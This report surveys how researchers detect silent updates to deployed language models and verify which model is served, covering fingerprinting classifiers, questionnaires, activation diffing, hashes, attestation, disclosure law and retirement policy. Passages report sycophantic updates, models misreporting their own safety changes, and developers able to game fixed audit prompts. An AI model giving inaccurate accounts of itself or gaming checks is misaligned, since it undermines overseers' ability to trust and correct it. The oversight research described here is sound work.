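If the old model's weights are open, researchers can test this directly by training one copy on safety examples and another on the same number of ordinary examples, then comparing both with the successor. For a closed model, the best available evidence is a dated statement from the developer about a safety update, along with changes in behaviour that begin on that date and are largest on sensitive prompts. OpenAI's October 2025 update to GPT-5 Instant would have been a good case for a researcher who had already collected ordinary conversations with the old version.

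### Recognising a model by its writing

Researchers can train a classifier to find features of style instead of choosing them in advance. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 11,000 replies from each of five chatbots, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They trained a classifier on 10,000 replies from each and tested it on the rest. It correctly identified which chatbot wrote a reply 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

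The classifier relied heavily on word choice. After the researchers removed punctuation and formatting and shuffled the words in each reply, a newly trained classifier was still right 88.9% of the time. A classifier given only the formatting was right 73.1% of the time. Different sampling settings for the same model were much harder to tell apart. Accuracy was at most 59.6%, where guessing would give 50%. A change in temperature is therefore unlikely to be mistaken for a change of model, which is useful when studying older models.

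Related models are harder to tell apart. The accuracy of Sun and colleagues' method fell to 59.8% on four sizes of Qwen2.5, where guessing would give 25%. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) reports a similar drop, from 80.4% for identifying a model's family to 49.6% for identifying the model itself. Modarres and colleagues distinguished Llama 3.1 70B from Llama 3.3 70B, two versions of the same size, in 66% of replies, where guessing would give 50%.

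These figures are for single replies, but a researcher can collect many. If a classifier is right about each reply 66% of the time and its mistakes are independent, the majority verdict on 100 replies will be right about 99.9% of the time. Researchers can therefore detect small differences between versions even if no single reply is convincing.

Modarres and colleagues also tested gradual change by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on maths problems with LoRA, then applying between 5% and 100% of the resulting change. As the strength increased, the models became easier to distinguish from the originals, but neighbouring versions remained hard to tell apart, especially for Llama. A developer's small updates could also pass unnoticed one at a time and still add up to a clear change. Researchers should therefore keep comparing an older model's current outputs with their first sample as well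 as with last month's.

A classifier can also test whether an update made an older model more like its successor. Sun and colleagues trained a classifier on replies from all but one of their models, then recorded which of those models it assigned the remaining model's replies to. A researcher could similarly train a classifier on replies from the successor and several unrelated models, then check whether it assigns more of the older model's replies to the successor after the update than before.

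However, the classifier has to choose one of the models it knows, so its choice is weak evidence that two models are related. For example, it attributed 82.8% of Grok's replies to ChatGPT. Shared training data can also make unrelated models sound alike, even when the training has nothing to do with safety. Classifiers could tell Llama and Gemma models apart 96.5% of the time before researchers trained their base versions on the same ChatGPT conversations, and 59.8% of the time afterwards.

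### Personality questionnaires

Many researchers give language models personality tests designed for people. The scores often reflect how a model answers questionnaires more than how it behaves, so a different score may not mean that an older model's personality has changed.

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave a 300-item Big Five questionnaire to 56 models and compared the results with those of 20,993 people. Some items count towards a trait and others count against it. Someone high in neuroticism should agree with "I worry about things" and disagree with "I keep my cool", but many models leaned the same way on both. If F is the average answer to items that count towards the trait and R is the average answer to those that count against it, then on a scale from 1 to 5

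trait = 3 + (F − R)/2  
response bias = (F + R)/2 − 3

A model that answers 4 to everything has an average trait score of 3 and a bias of 1. If an update makes it answer 3 to everything, its neuroticism seems to fall by one point on a questionnaire that contains only items like "I worry about things". The trait score from the formula stays at 3 because only the bias has changed.

Response bias accounted for 81 to 90% of the variation between models, compared with 9 to 16% of the variation between people. Five models gave the same answer to all 300 items. The bias was smaller in the ten proprietary models but did not disappear, so questionnaires need to balance both kinds of item even for the most capable models.

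Models' answers can also depend on how the researcher presents the questions. In *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026), four models' answers stayed very consistent after paraphrasing, averaging 0.913 where 1 is perfect consistency. Consistency fell to 0.407 when the researchers reordered the answer options. In *CAPE* (2025), changing the order of the questions shifted the profiles of Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B but not those of two GPT models. A researcher can avoid some of these effects by using exactly the same questionnaire each time or by averaging over many orders.

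The app and the API can also give different results. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) compares seven models through both and reports lower hostility scores through the API, which is surprising if apps have stricter safety measures. Switching between the app and the API from one test to the next could therefore be mistaken for a change in personality.

Training can also affect the questionnaire's precision. According to *Evaluation Drift in LLM Personality Induction* (2026), models' scores varied about 15 to 33% less after fine-tuning. An updated model might therefore seem to have a more settled character partly because it is less sensitive to wording.

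A model's questionnaire scores may be stable and still be a poor guide to how it behaves in conversation. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi et al., 2025) compared eight open models' questionnaire results with how likely the models were to give particular replies to real users' messages. Human raters had linked each reply to certain values or traits. Two questionnaires on the same subject ranked a model's traits or values similarly, with average correlations of 0.74 and 0.77, but the correlations between questionnaires and replies were only 0.11 to 0.31. To find out whether an older model has become colder, it makes more sense to measure the warmth of its replies than to ask it whether it is warm.

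### Comparing the internals of two versions

Researchers who have the weights of both versions can compare the models' internal activity as well as their replies. They can use persona vectors to measure how far a model has shifted on a trait they have chosen. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that trait scores taken from activations varied less with wording than questionnaire scores did. With other methods, researchers can look for differences without choosing a trait first.

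*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes a simple way to compare a model before and after finetuning. The researchers gave both versions the same 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text and averaged the difference between the versions' activations on the first five tokens. They then translated this difference into words. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the words included "stocks" and "investments", although the web text was unrelated to finance.

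An AI agent with this information was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the training as an agent that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details. But the trace mostly disappeared when the researchers mixed unrelated text into the training data. Developers often combine a safety update with other training, so its trace could be much fainter than in these experiments.

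A crosscoder learns a shared set of features from the activations of two models. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) reserved some features for each model to make differences easier to find. They used this version to compare models with different designs, which is useful when a successor isn't just a retrained version of the older model. In OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B, they found a feature that controls whether the model refuses to reproduce copyrighted text. They confirmed its role by showing that strengthening or weakening it changed the model's replies. In a test with artificial data, their version detected more of the true differences than a standard crosscoder but generally also raised more false alarms.

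Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that comparing models' internals might have flagged the sycophantic GPT-4o update before its release. Only OpenAI could have done this, because outsiders didn't have the weights. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) may be better suited to an older model that a developer has lightly retrained, because the method is designed for subtle changes within a single architecture.

Researchers who can see only an older model's replies may be at less of a disadvantage than this suggests. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of finding unexpected differences between models. An improved method in which a language model describes the differences did about as well as one that uses a sparse autoencoder, and its descriptions were usually more abstract. These researchers can still use this kind of method because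 it needs only the models' replies.

### Can a model describe how it has changed?

Asking a chatbot whether it has changed takes little effort. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether fine-tuned models could report changes in their own safety, including changes their creators had not intended.

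Researchers downloaded 213 fine-tuned versions of Qwen3 14B and Gemma 3 12B, which other people had trained for purposes not necessarily related to safety. They gave the original and fine-tuned models 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories, such as weapons, fraud and privacy. A language model scored each reply from 1 to 5 for how fully it complied. The researchers then compared each fine-tuned model's average score in each category with the original model's to see whether it had become safer, riskier or neither.

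The researchers then asked the fine-tuned models about these changes. They also trained introspection adapters, small additions to a model that help it answer such questions. Their own version, a delta-aware adapter, processes the original model's calculations separately from the changes fine-tuning made to them. For comparison, they trained a probe to predict the right answer directly from the model's activations.

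The table gives the percentage of correct answers for fine-tuned models that the researchers had not used in training. The new categories, which they had also held back from training, are financial advice, sexual content, copyright and political persuasion.

| Method | Qwen, familiar categories | Gemma, familiar categories | Qwen, new categories | Gemma, new categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
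| Always giving the most common answer | 64.6 | 53.7 | 48.4 | 51.0 |
| Asking the fine-tuned model directly | 12.9 | 29.4 | 22.3 | 31.8 |
| Probe | 66.4 | 50.9 | 45.0 | 47.1 |
| Standard adapter | 71.6 | 52.7 | 47.0 | 43.6 |
| Delta-aware adapter | 72.6 | 60.6 | 56.3 | 51.9 |

Without an adapter, the models did worse than random guessing in every case. A user who asks an older model whether its safety behaviour has changed should therefore disregard its answer.

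The delta-aware adapter gave the most correct answers in all four columns, but it sometimes did only slightly better than always giving the most common answer. For Gemma on new categories, the difference was less than one percentage point. In that test, the adapter scored 26.3 on macro-F1, which gives equal weight to "safer", "unchanged" and "riskier". Random guessing scored 31.3, so the adapter was probably relying heavily on the most common answer.

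Yoshida and colleagues also asked for written descriptions of the changes. Both kinds of adapter improved the descriptions for both models in every test setting, and the delta-aware version did best. GPT-5.6 Luna graded the descriptions against reports that a language model had written from the two models' actual replies, so the scores depend partly on the quality of those reports.

The adapters might help a developer decide which safety tests to run first after an update. Outsiders can't use them on closed models such as GPT-4o, because using them requires the model's weights and a separate copy of the fine-tuning changes. The experiment measured compliance with harmful requests, not warmth or formality. To get a model to report changes in its tone, a developer would first have to measure the tone of many fine-tuned models, then train an adapter on examples of those changes.

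## Can outsiders verify that they are served the model that was evaluated?

Outsiders currently can't verify this. Abraham and Bucknall looked at nine developers for a chain of custody, a checkable link from a published safety evaluation to the model that answers a user's request, and did not find a complete one. Outsiders can often show that a model has changed, but verification requires showing that it hasn't, which is much harder.

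### Why it is hard to prove that nothing changed

A researcher can show that a served system has changed by finding one difference that chance can't explain, but to show that it hasn't changed, she would have to rule out differences on every prompt, for every user and at every hour.

Suppose a router sends one request in 1,000, chosen at random, to a different model. An outsider who sends 500 requests has about a 61% chance (0.999⁵⁰⁰) of never reaching that model. They would need about 3,000 requests for a 95% chance of reaching it, and they might not recognise its reply. If the router instead redirects only messages about suicide, requests about other topics will not reveal it.

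Outsiders can't reliably tell whether a model has changed by saving old replies and checking for exact matches. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) points out that differences between servers can change a model's replies even at a temperature of 0. An unchanged model can therefore fail the check. A changed model can also pass it by repeating all the old replies.

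Developers are also removing some of the settings that make testing easier. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* records that version 2026-10-21 of its API no longer accepts a temperature setting, so researchers can't use border inputs in the usual way with that version.

An evaluation of the old version is also a poor guide to the new one. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* gives a proof that tests of a model's visible replies can't reliably determine whether it will stay aligned after an update. Outsiders therefore need to know when a model has changed, so that someone can evaluate it again.

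Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, shows how quickly an evaluation can go out of date. In September 2025 he asked four models to decide how much to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university. A year later, two of the models had been retired and a third was no longer available through the service he had used. The fourth, gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, had the same name but showed a significantly different pattern of bias. It still favoured founders from elite universities, but only about four-fifths as much.

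OpenAI says that the configuration of its infrastructure changes a few times a year, and that these changes can affect the output of an unchanged model. Such a change could explain the result, but Facchini found no document showing that one happened between his tests.

### What developers disclose

Abraham and Bucknall's Silent Updates Scorecard has 29 questions for developers and four more for hosts, which are companies that serve models made by others. One rater scored nine developers and seven hosts using public documents and ordinary API access. A co-author then checked whether the evidence supported the scores but did not score the companies independently.

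| What an outsider can find | Developers |
|---|---|
| Model names with a version or date | 9 of 9 |
| Numerical safety results | 7 of 9 |
| A documented way to request one fixed version | 5 of 9 |
| Release notes that mark safety-relevant changes | 2 of 9 |
| A list of the snapshots that aliases point to | 2 of 9 |
| A safety evaluation that names the exact snapshot tested | 1 of 9 |
| The exact snapshot behind the chat app | 0 of 7 |
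| A way to link an API reply to an evaluation | 0 of 9 |

OpenAI scored the most points, 23 out of 37, and Meta the fewest, with 8. Cohere, which makes models for businesses, was scored out of 35 because the questions about chat apps did not apply to it. Its 22 points gave it a slightly higher percentage than OpenAI. These scores measure what companies disclose, so a developer's score does not show whether it keeps its models stable or changes them secretly.

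Developers generally publish serious safety evaluations but rarely say exactly which version they tested. Abraham and Bucknall give the example of GPT-5, for which OpenAI published a 40-page system card with safety scores for models it called gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main. Programmers using the API can request a snapshot called gpt-5-2025-08-07, but OpenAI doesn't explain in the card which of the evaluated models it corresponds to, if either. A researcher who gets different scores therefore can't tell whether the model changed or she tested a different one.

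Even if the system card had named the snapshot, an outsider would have to trust OpenAI to serve it. The model name returned with a reply is OpenAI's own statement, and she can't check the weights, system prompt or classifiers behind it. OpenAI's usage policies apply to the whole service, so she also can't tell which revision of the policies governed the evaluated model. She can test this snapshot only until December 11, 2026, when OpenAI will shut it down.

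Anthropic came closest to fully linking the model it evaluated to the one it serves. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic states that it ran the evaluations on the final released snapshot, which programmers can request by name. However, some dangerous-capability scores are the highest from several internal snapshots, including versions without safeguards. Those scores provide a useful, cautious estimate of what the model could do, but they don't describe the model that customers use.

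Another audit, *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, reached a similar conclusion about seven developers and six hosts. None of the 13 companies had public documents that did all three things the audit required: identify the evaluated version, show which version was answering through the API, and explain when a change in behaviour would lead to a new evaluation.

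The ICML researchers also ran four small tests, or probes, of deployed models:

- One looked at safety responses that redirect the user without refusing, which a simple count of refusals would miss.
- Another compared DeepSeek V3 across different endpoints.
- A third compared languages within a single deployment.
- The last repeated tests over 30 days with settings meant to remove randomness.

Behaviour varied with the type of response, the endpoint, the language and the date. The researchers could not attribute this variation to a particular cause, such as new weights, a different prompt or a moderation filter. A single unchanged model can be more cautious in one language than in another, so the differences between languages need not reflect an update. The 30-day probe is more relevant to older models, but even in that probe a change in hardware could look like a change in the model.

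### One version name, two kinds of behaviour

An API can return the same version name for systems that behave very differently. *The name is not the model*, a researcher's post on the forum LessWrong, describes a test of gemini-3.1-pro-preview. The researcher sent each of 100 harmful requests directly through Google and through OpenRouter at the same time, with the same system prompt encouraging the model to be as helpful as possible. Eleven language models graded the replies. By their median ratings, 57% of the replies from OpenRouter were harmful, compared with 12% of those from Google.

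He then used OpenRouter to reach the model by two routes. Both returned the name gemini-3.1-pro-preview-20260219, but the model complied with about 27% of requests on one route and only a few per cent on the other. Turning off Google's adjustable safety filters barely changed compliance on the direct connection, so those filters don't explain why compliance there was low. Over twelve days, compliance through OpenRouter under the dated name also fell from 57% to 19%.

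The test covered one model and 100 prompts, and the model changed its decision on 36 of them between two runs that both ended at 57%. The labels for the two routes also come from OpenRouter. Still, a gap of 45 percentage points is too large to dismiss as chance.

The post concludes that a check of the weights would have missed the cause, because the difference was in the software around them. The evidence doesn't establish this, because the experiments could not determine whether both routes used the same weights. The general concern is still justified, since even a perfect check of the weights would not detect a new system prompt, classifier or router.

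### Technical ways to verify a model

Several technical methods could give outsiders better evidence than a model name. They prove different things, and each covers only the parts of the served system that the developer includes.

**Content hashes.** A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, called a hash. The same file always produces the same hash, but changing a single weight produces a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash. A developer could publish the hash of the weights it evaluated without revealing the weights.

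The developer could cover the rest of the served system in the same way:

system hash = H(H(weights) ‖ H(system prompt) ‖ H(classifiers) ‖ H(router))

Here H is the hash function and ‖ means joining the strings. A change to any component changes the system hash. If the developer publishes all four component hashes, outsiders can also see which one changed. A short system prompt needs extra protection, because someone could guess likely wordings and hash each one. Adding a long secret random number to the prompt before hashing prevents this.

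The hosting company Replicate already uses something similar. Replicate's *Model versions* explains that retraining a model, fixing its code or updating other software it depends on creates a new version. According to Abraham and Bucknall, Replicate identifies each version by a content hash and keeps old versions available. They argue that an evaluator who records the hash can later verify that the served model is bit-for-bit identical. However, a customer sees only the identifier and the reply, which don't prove which files the server used, so she still has to trust Replicate to run the matching ones.

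**Secure hardware.** Remote attestation addresses that weakness. The manufacturer gives a chip a private key and certifies that the key belongs to a genuine chip. When the server starts, the chip hashes the software it loads into a protected area, and that software hashes the weights before using them. A user sends a random number, and the chip returns a signed statement containing the number and the hashes. The number shows that the statement is new, and the signature that it came from a genuine chip.

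If the protected software also signs each request and reply, the user can check that the reply came from the evaluated weights. The user still has to trust the chip's manufacturer and assume that nobody has broken the chip's security. Someone also has to inspect the protected software, because nobody can tell what an unknown program does from its hash. The extra computation is usually small compared with running the model, but the developer needs suitable chips and may have to redesign its service around them.

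Attestation can cover a prompt, classifier or router if it runs inside the protected area. A router outside that area could still send a message to another model, but the reply would lack the expected signature, so a user who checked every reply would notice. The check would also fail if a classifier outside the area silently blocked or replaced a reply.

A cryptographic **proof of inference** lets users check, without trusting a chip, that a reply came from a particular set of weights. The developer first commits to the weights, for example by publishing their hash. For each reply, it then computes a proof that running those weights on the input gives that output. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights, and checking takes far less computation than running the model.

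Producing these proofs is very expensive. A model that uses 100 billion weights for each token performs roughly 200 billion operations per token, so a reply of 500 tokens takes about 100 trillion. The proof has to account for all of them, and proving a calculation usually takes orders of magnitude more computing than doing it. The developer could prove only a random sample of replies. If it proves a share q of replies and each proof costs k times as much as the reply, the total cost is

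1 + qk

times the original cost. If k is 1,000, for example, proving one reply in 1,000 doubles the bill.

If a share s of replies comes from the wrong model, the chance that a sample of m replies includes at least one of them is

1 − (1 − s)ᵐ

If 1% of replies came from the wrong model, an auditor who checked a sample of 300 would catch the substitution about 95% of the time. The developer has to record every reply before it learns which ones the auditor will choose. Otherwise, it could use the right model only for those.

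A statistical check takes much less computation. The developer records a compact summary of the model's activations for each reply, and an auditor with a trusted copy of the weights recalculates a sample of these summaries to compare. The auditor's copy can process a finished reply all at once instead of generating it token by token, so each check should take no more computation than the original reply. Checking 1% of replies would then add at most about 1% to the total computation. However, the auditor has to allow for rounding differences between chips, so a very small change to the model might go undetected.

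**Depositing weights.** Statistical checks on a closed model require someone outside the company to have its weights. A developer could deposit them with a trusted auditor, who could repeat the published evaluations and compare the copy's replies with those of the public service. The auditor could also keep testing an old model after the developer retires it. A model with 100 billion weights takes up about 200 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so storage is cheap. The larger costs are the computers needed to run the model and protection against theft, since anyone who stole the file could use the model without safeguards.

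| Method | What it can establish | Coverage of prompts, classifiers and routers |
|---|---|---|
| Content hash | Two files are identical | Only those the developer hashes too |
| Attestation | A server ran particular files | Only those inside the protected area |
| Cryptographic proof | A reply came from committed weights and a given input | Only if the proof includes their calculations |
| Statistical check | A reply closely matches a trusted copy's calculations | The prompt if recorded, but usually not classifiers or routers |
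| Deposited weights | The auditor can test the evaluated model | Only those the developer deposits too |

Even the strongest of these methods would only show that the model being served is the one that was evaluated. It could not show that the evaluation was good, or that the model was warm, honest or safe.

It would be a sensible start for developers to publish hashes of every component of an older model for its users. A developer could still lie about what it was running, but it would have to make a specific, dated claim that an auditor or regulator could later disprove.

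### Contract terms that restrict testing

Independent researchers may also need permission to test a model. Abraham and Bucknall found that the terms of six of the nine developers contain restrictions that could limit benchmarking. Cohere explicitly prohibits using its service for benchmarking. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI place restrictions on using their services to develop competing products, which a company might interpret as covering some tests. The host Together AI prohibits "competitive analysis or benchmarking".

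These two kinds of restriction are not equally serious. A ban on competing products may not affect an academic who measures whether GPT-4o has become colder, since she isn't obviously building one. The Scorecard still counts both restrictions as failures because researchers can't be sure how a company would apply its terms. In July 2025 Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access to Claude under a clause about competing products, and press reports mentioned benchmarking as one of Anthropic's concerns.

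Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour for good-faith testing. Researchers could qualify by explaining their methods, having no commercial purpose and notifying the company within a set period. The safe harbour would help with any test in this field, but researchers should notify the company only after collecting their data, so that it can't give the test prompts special treatment.

### What the law requires when a model changes

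The European Union and California both have rules that can apply when a developer changes an existing model, but neither set gives the public a complete record of changes.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to comply with parts of the AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says developers who follow the code's safety chapter must carry out a full risk assessment before significantly updating an existing model or releasing a new one. They must also submit a safety report before release and update it as the risks change, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

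The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) applies only to models that pose systemic risks, roughly those capable enough to cause large-scale harm. It covers models, not the AI systems built on them. Developers must consider the wider system when they assess a model's risks, but a new system prompt or router won't necessarily count as a significant update to the model.

California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires developers to publish a transparency report on their websites before or when they deploy a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one (Mayer Brown, 2025). The report's contents include the release date, supported languages and intended uses, according to the law firm ZwillGen. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have further duties, such as publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

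The law defines catastrophic risks as those involving harm to more than 50 people or over $1 billion in damage from a single incident, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). A colder tone falls far short of that threshold. An update like OpenAI's October 2025 change to GPT-5 Instant could matter a great deal to people in distress, but a developer could reasonably argue that it was not a substantial modification.

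Abraham and Bucknall object that rules of this kind use words such as "material" and "substantial" without defining how much behaviour has to change. The European Commission has suggested a threshold based on computing power, but that threshold mainly concerns fine-tuning. A new classifier or system prompt can change a model's replies with hardly any training.

In New York City, employers who use automated hiring tools can rely on a legally required bias audit for up to a year. But Facchini found no developer that promises a year's notice before it retires a model, and no contract that guarantees a model will stay the same. An employer could therefore hold a valid audit of a model that no longer exists.

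### Three triggers for disclosure

Abraham and Bucknall propose replacing vague terms with three triggers, each with its own duty.

| Trigger | Example | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large change in refusals on a fixed safety test, or a new dangerous ability | Evaluate the model again in full |
| Drift | A measurable shift in replies across a large set of prompts | Update the documentation |
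| Component | A new system prompt, classifier or router | Record and disclose the change within a set period |

The component trigger would most affect what users know about older models. It would have covered ChatGPT's safety router in September 2025 and the word limits that Anthropic added to Claude Code in April 2026, even though neither change involved new weights. The drift trigger could cover a change in tone, but only if the test prompts and measurements could detect one.

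Fixed tests give developers an incentive to do well on those specific tests. If a regulator measured drift with 1,000 known prompts, a developer could keep the model's replies to them stable while its other behaviour changed. Abraham and Bucknall suggest rotating the prompts or letting qualified outsiders use secret ones, but acknowledge that this would only reduce the problem.

Overall scores can also hide important changes. Suppose an old version handles 900 of 1,000 harmful requests safely and an update raises this to 930. The update may have fixed 50 failures and introduced 20 new ones. *SURE*, by Han, Jung and Lee, proposes comparing versions prompt by prompt on a frozen test set before release. The comparison produces a short record and a decision to release the update, block it or refer it for further review. A developer could publish the record without revealing the prompts.

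Abraham and Bucknall expect developers to oppose parts of the trigger system because of the compliance costs, the greater exposure to audits and the loss of flexibility. The proposal also leaves open the hardest decision, where to set the numerical thresholds, because the numbers it gives are only illustrations. Thresholds that are too low would force developers to report changes that nobody notices, while thresholds that are too high could let many small updates transform an old model without triggering a report.

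### Reasons for secrecy

Developers have some good reasons to keep details private. An attacker who knows exactly what a classifier looks for can reword a request to avoid it. Anthropic made a similar argument for hiding Fable 5's safeguards, which it later made visible. Full system prompts, routing rules and weights can also be valuable to competitors.

When someone finds a way around a model's safeguards, a developer may need to block it within hours, and a long public review would leave users exposed. The developer can still give a quick fix a version number. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (2025) describes a system in which engineers deploy new guardrails alongside the old ones. Each version stays unchanged, so a new one can't disrupt those already in use, and engineers can switch back immediately if it fails.

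These arguments support withholding how a safeguard works, at least for a while, but not hiding that it changed. If a developer reports the date it replaced a classifier, researchers know when to repeat their tests and attackers learn very little. Anthropic did much the same with Fable 5's new classifier in July 2026. If even the date could help an attacker, the developer could tell a regulator first and the public a few weeks later.

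### Access to retired models

Researchers need access to an old model to check whether its successor behaves differently. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), the company acknowledges that retiring models restricts research on them and explains that the cost of keeping models available rises roughly in proportion to their number.

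Outsiders may be unable to use a model even if it has been preserved. API requests to most of Anthropic's retired models return an error. Claude Opus 3 is an exception. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paying users can still choose it in the Claude app, and researchers can apply for API access, which the company intends to grant generously. Anthropic has not promised the same access to other models.

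| Model | Status on the developer's own API, December 5, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 3 | Retired January 5, 2026, but available on request |
| Claude Opus 4 | Retired June 15, 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Retired August 5, 2026 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Retired November 30, 2026 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025 snapshot) | Available until December 11, 2026 |
| GPT-4o (August and November 2024 snapshots) | Available until January 14, 2027 |

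Other companies sometimes offer a model for longer than its developer does. Abraham and Bucknall found that Amazon's Bedrock service planned to offer Claude 3 Haiku for 143 days after Anthropic retired it. This can give researchers more time, but the two services may use different filters and settings, so Bedrock's replies are an imperfect substitute for those from Anthropic's API.

OpenAI's retirement policy does not commit it to preserving weights. OpenAI may let some customers pay for dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date. The policy promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline. OpenAI announced the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 shutdowns only three months ahead. Facchini notes that OpenAI gave no reason for the shorter notice for GPT-4.1, and that Mistral gave three months' notice for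 a model when its policy promised six.

Anthropic has promised to preserve model weights and a report on each model's deployment, including interviews with the model. The promise does not mention old classifiers, routers or serving software. If Anthropic made Claude Opus 4 available again, researchers could combine the weights with the system prompts in Anthropic's public archive, but they might still be unable to recreate the service that people used in 2025.
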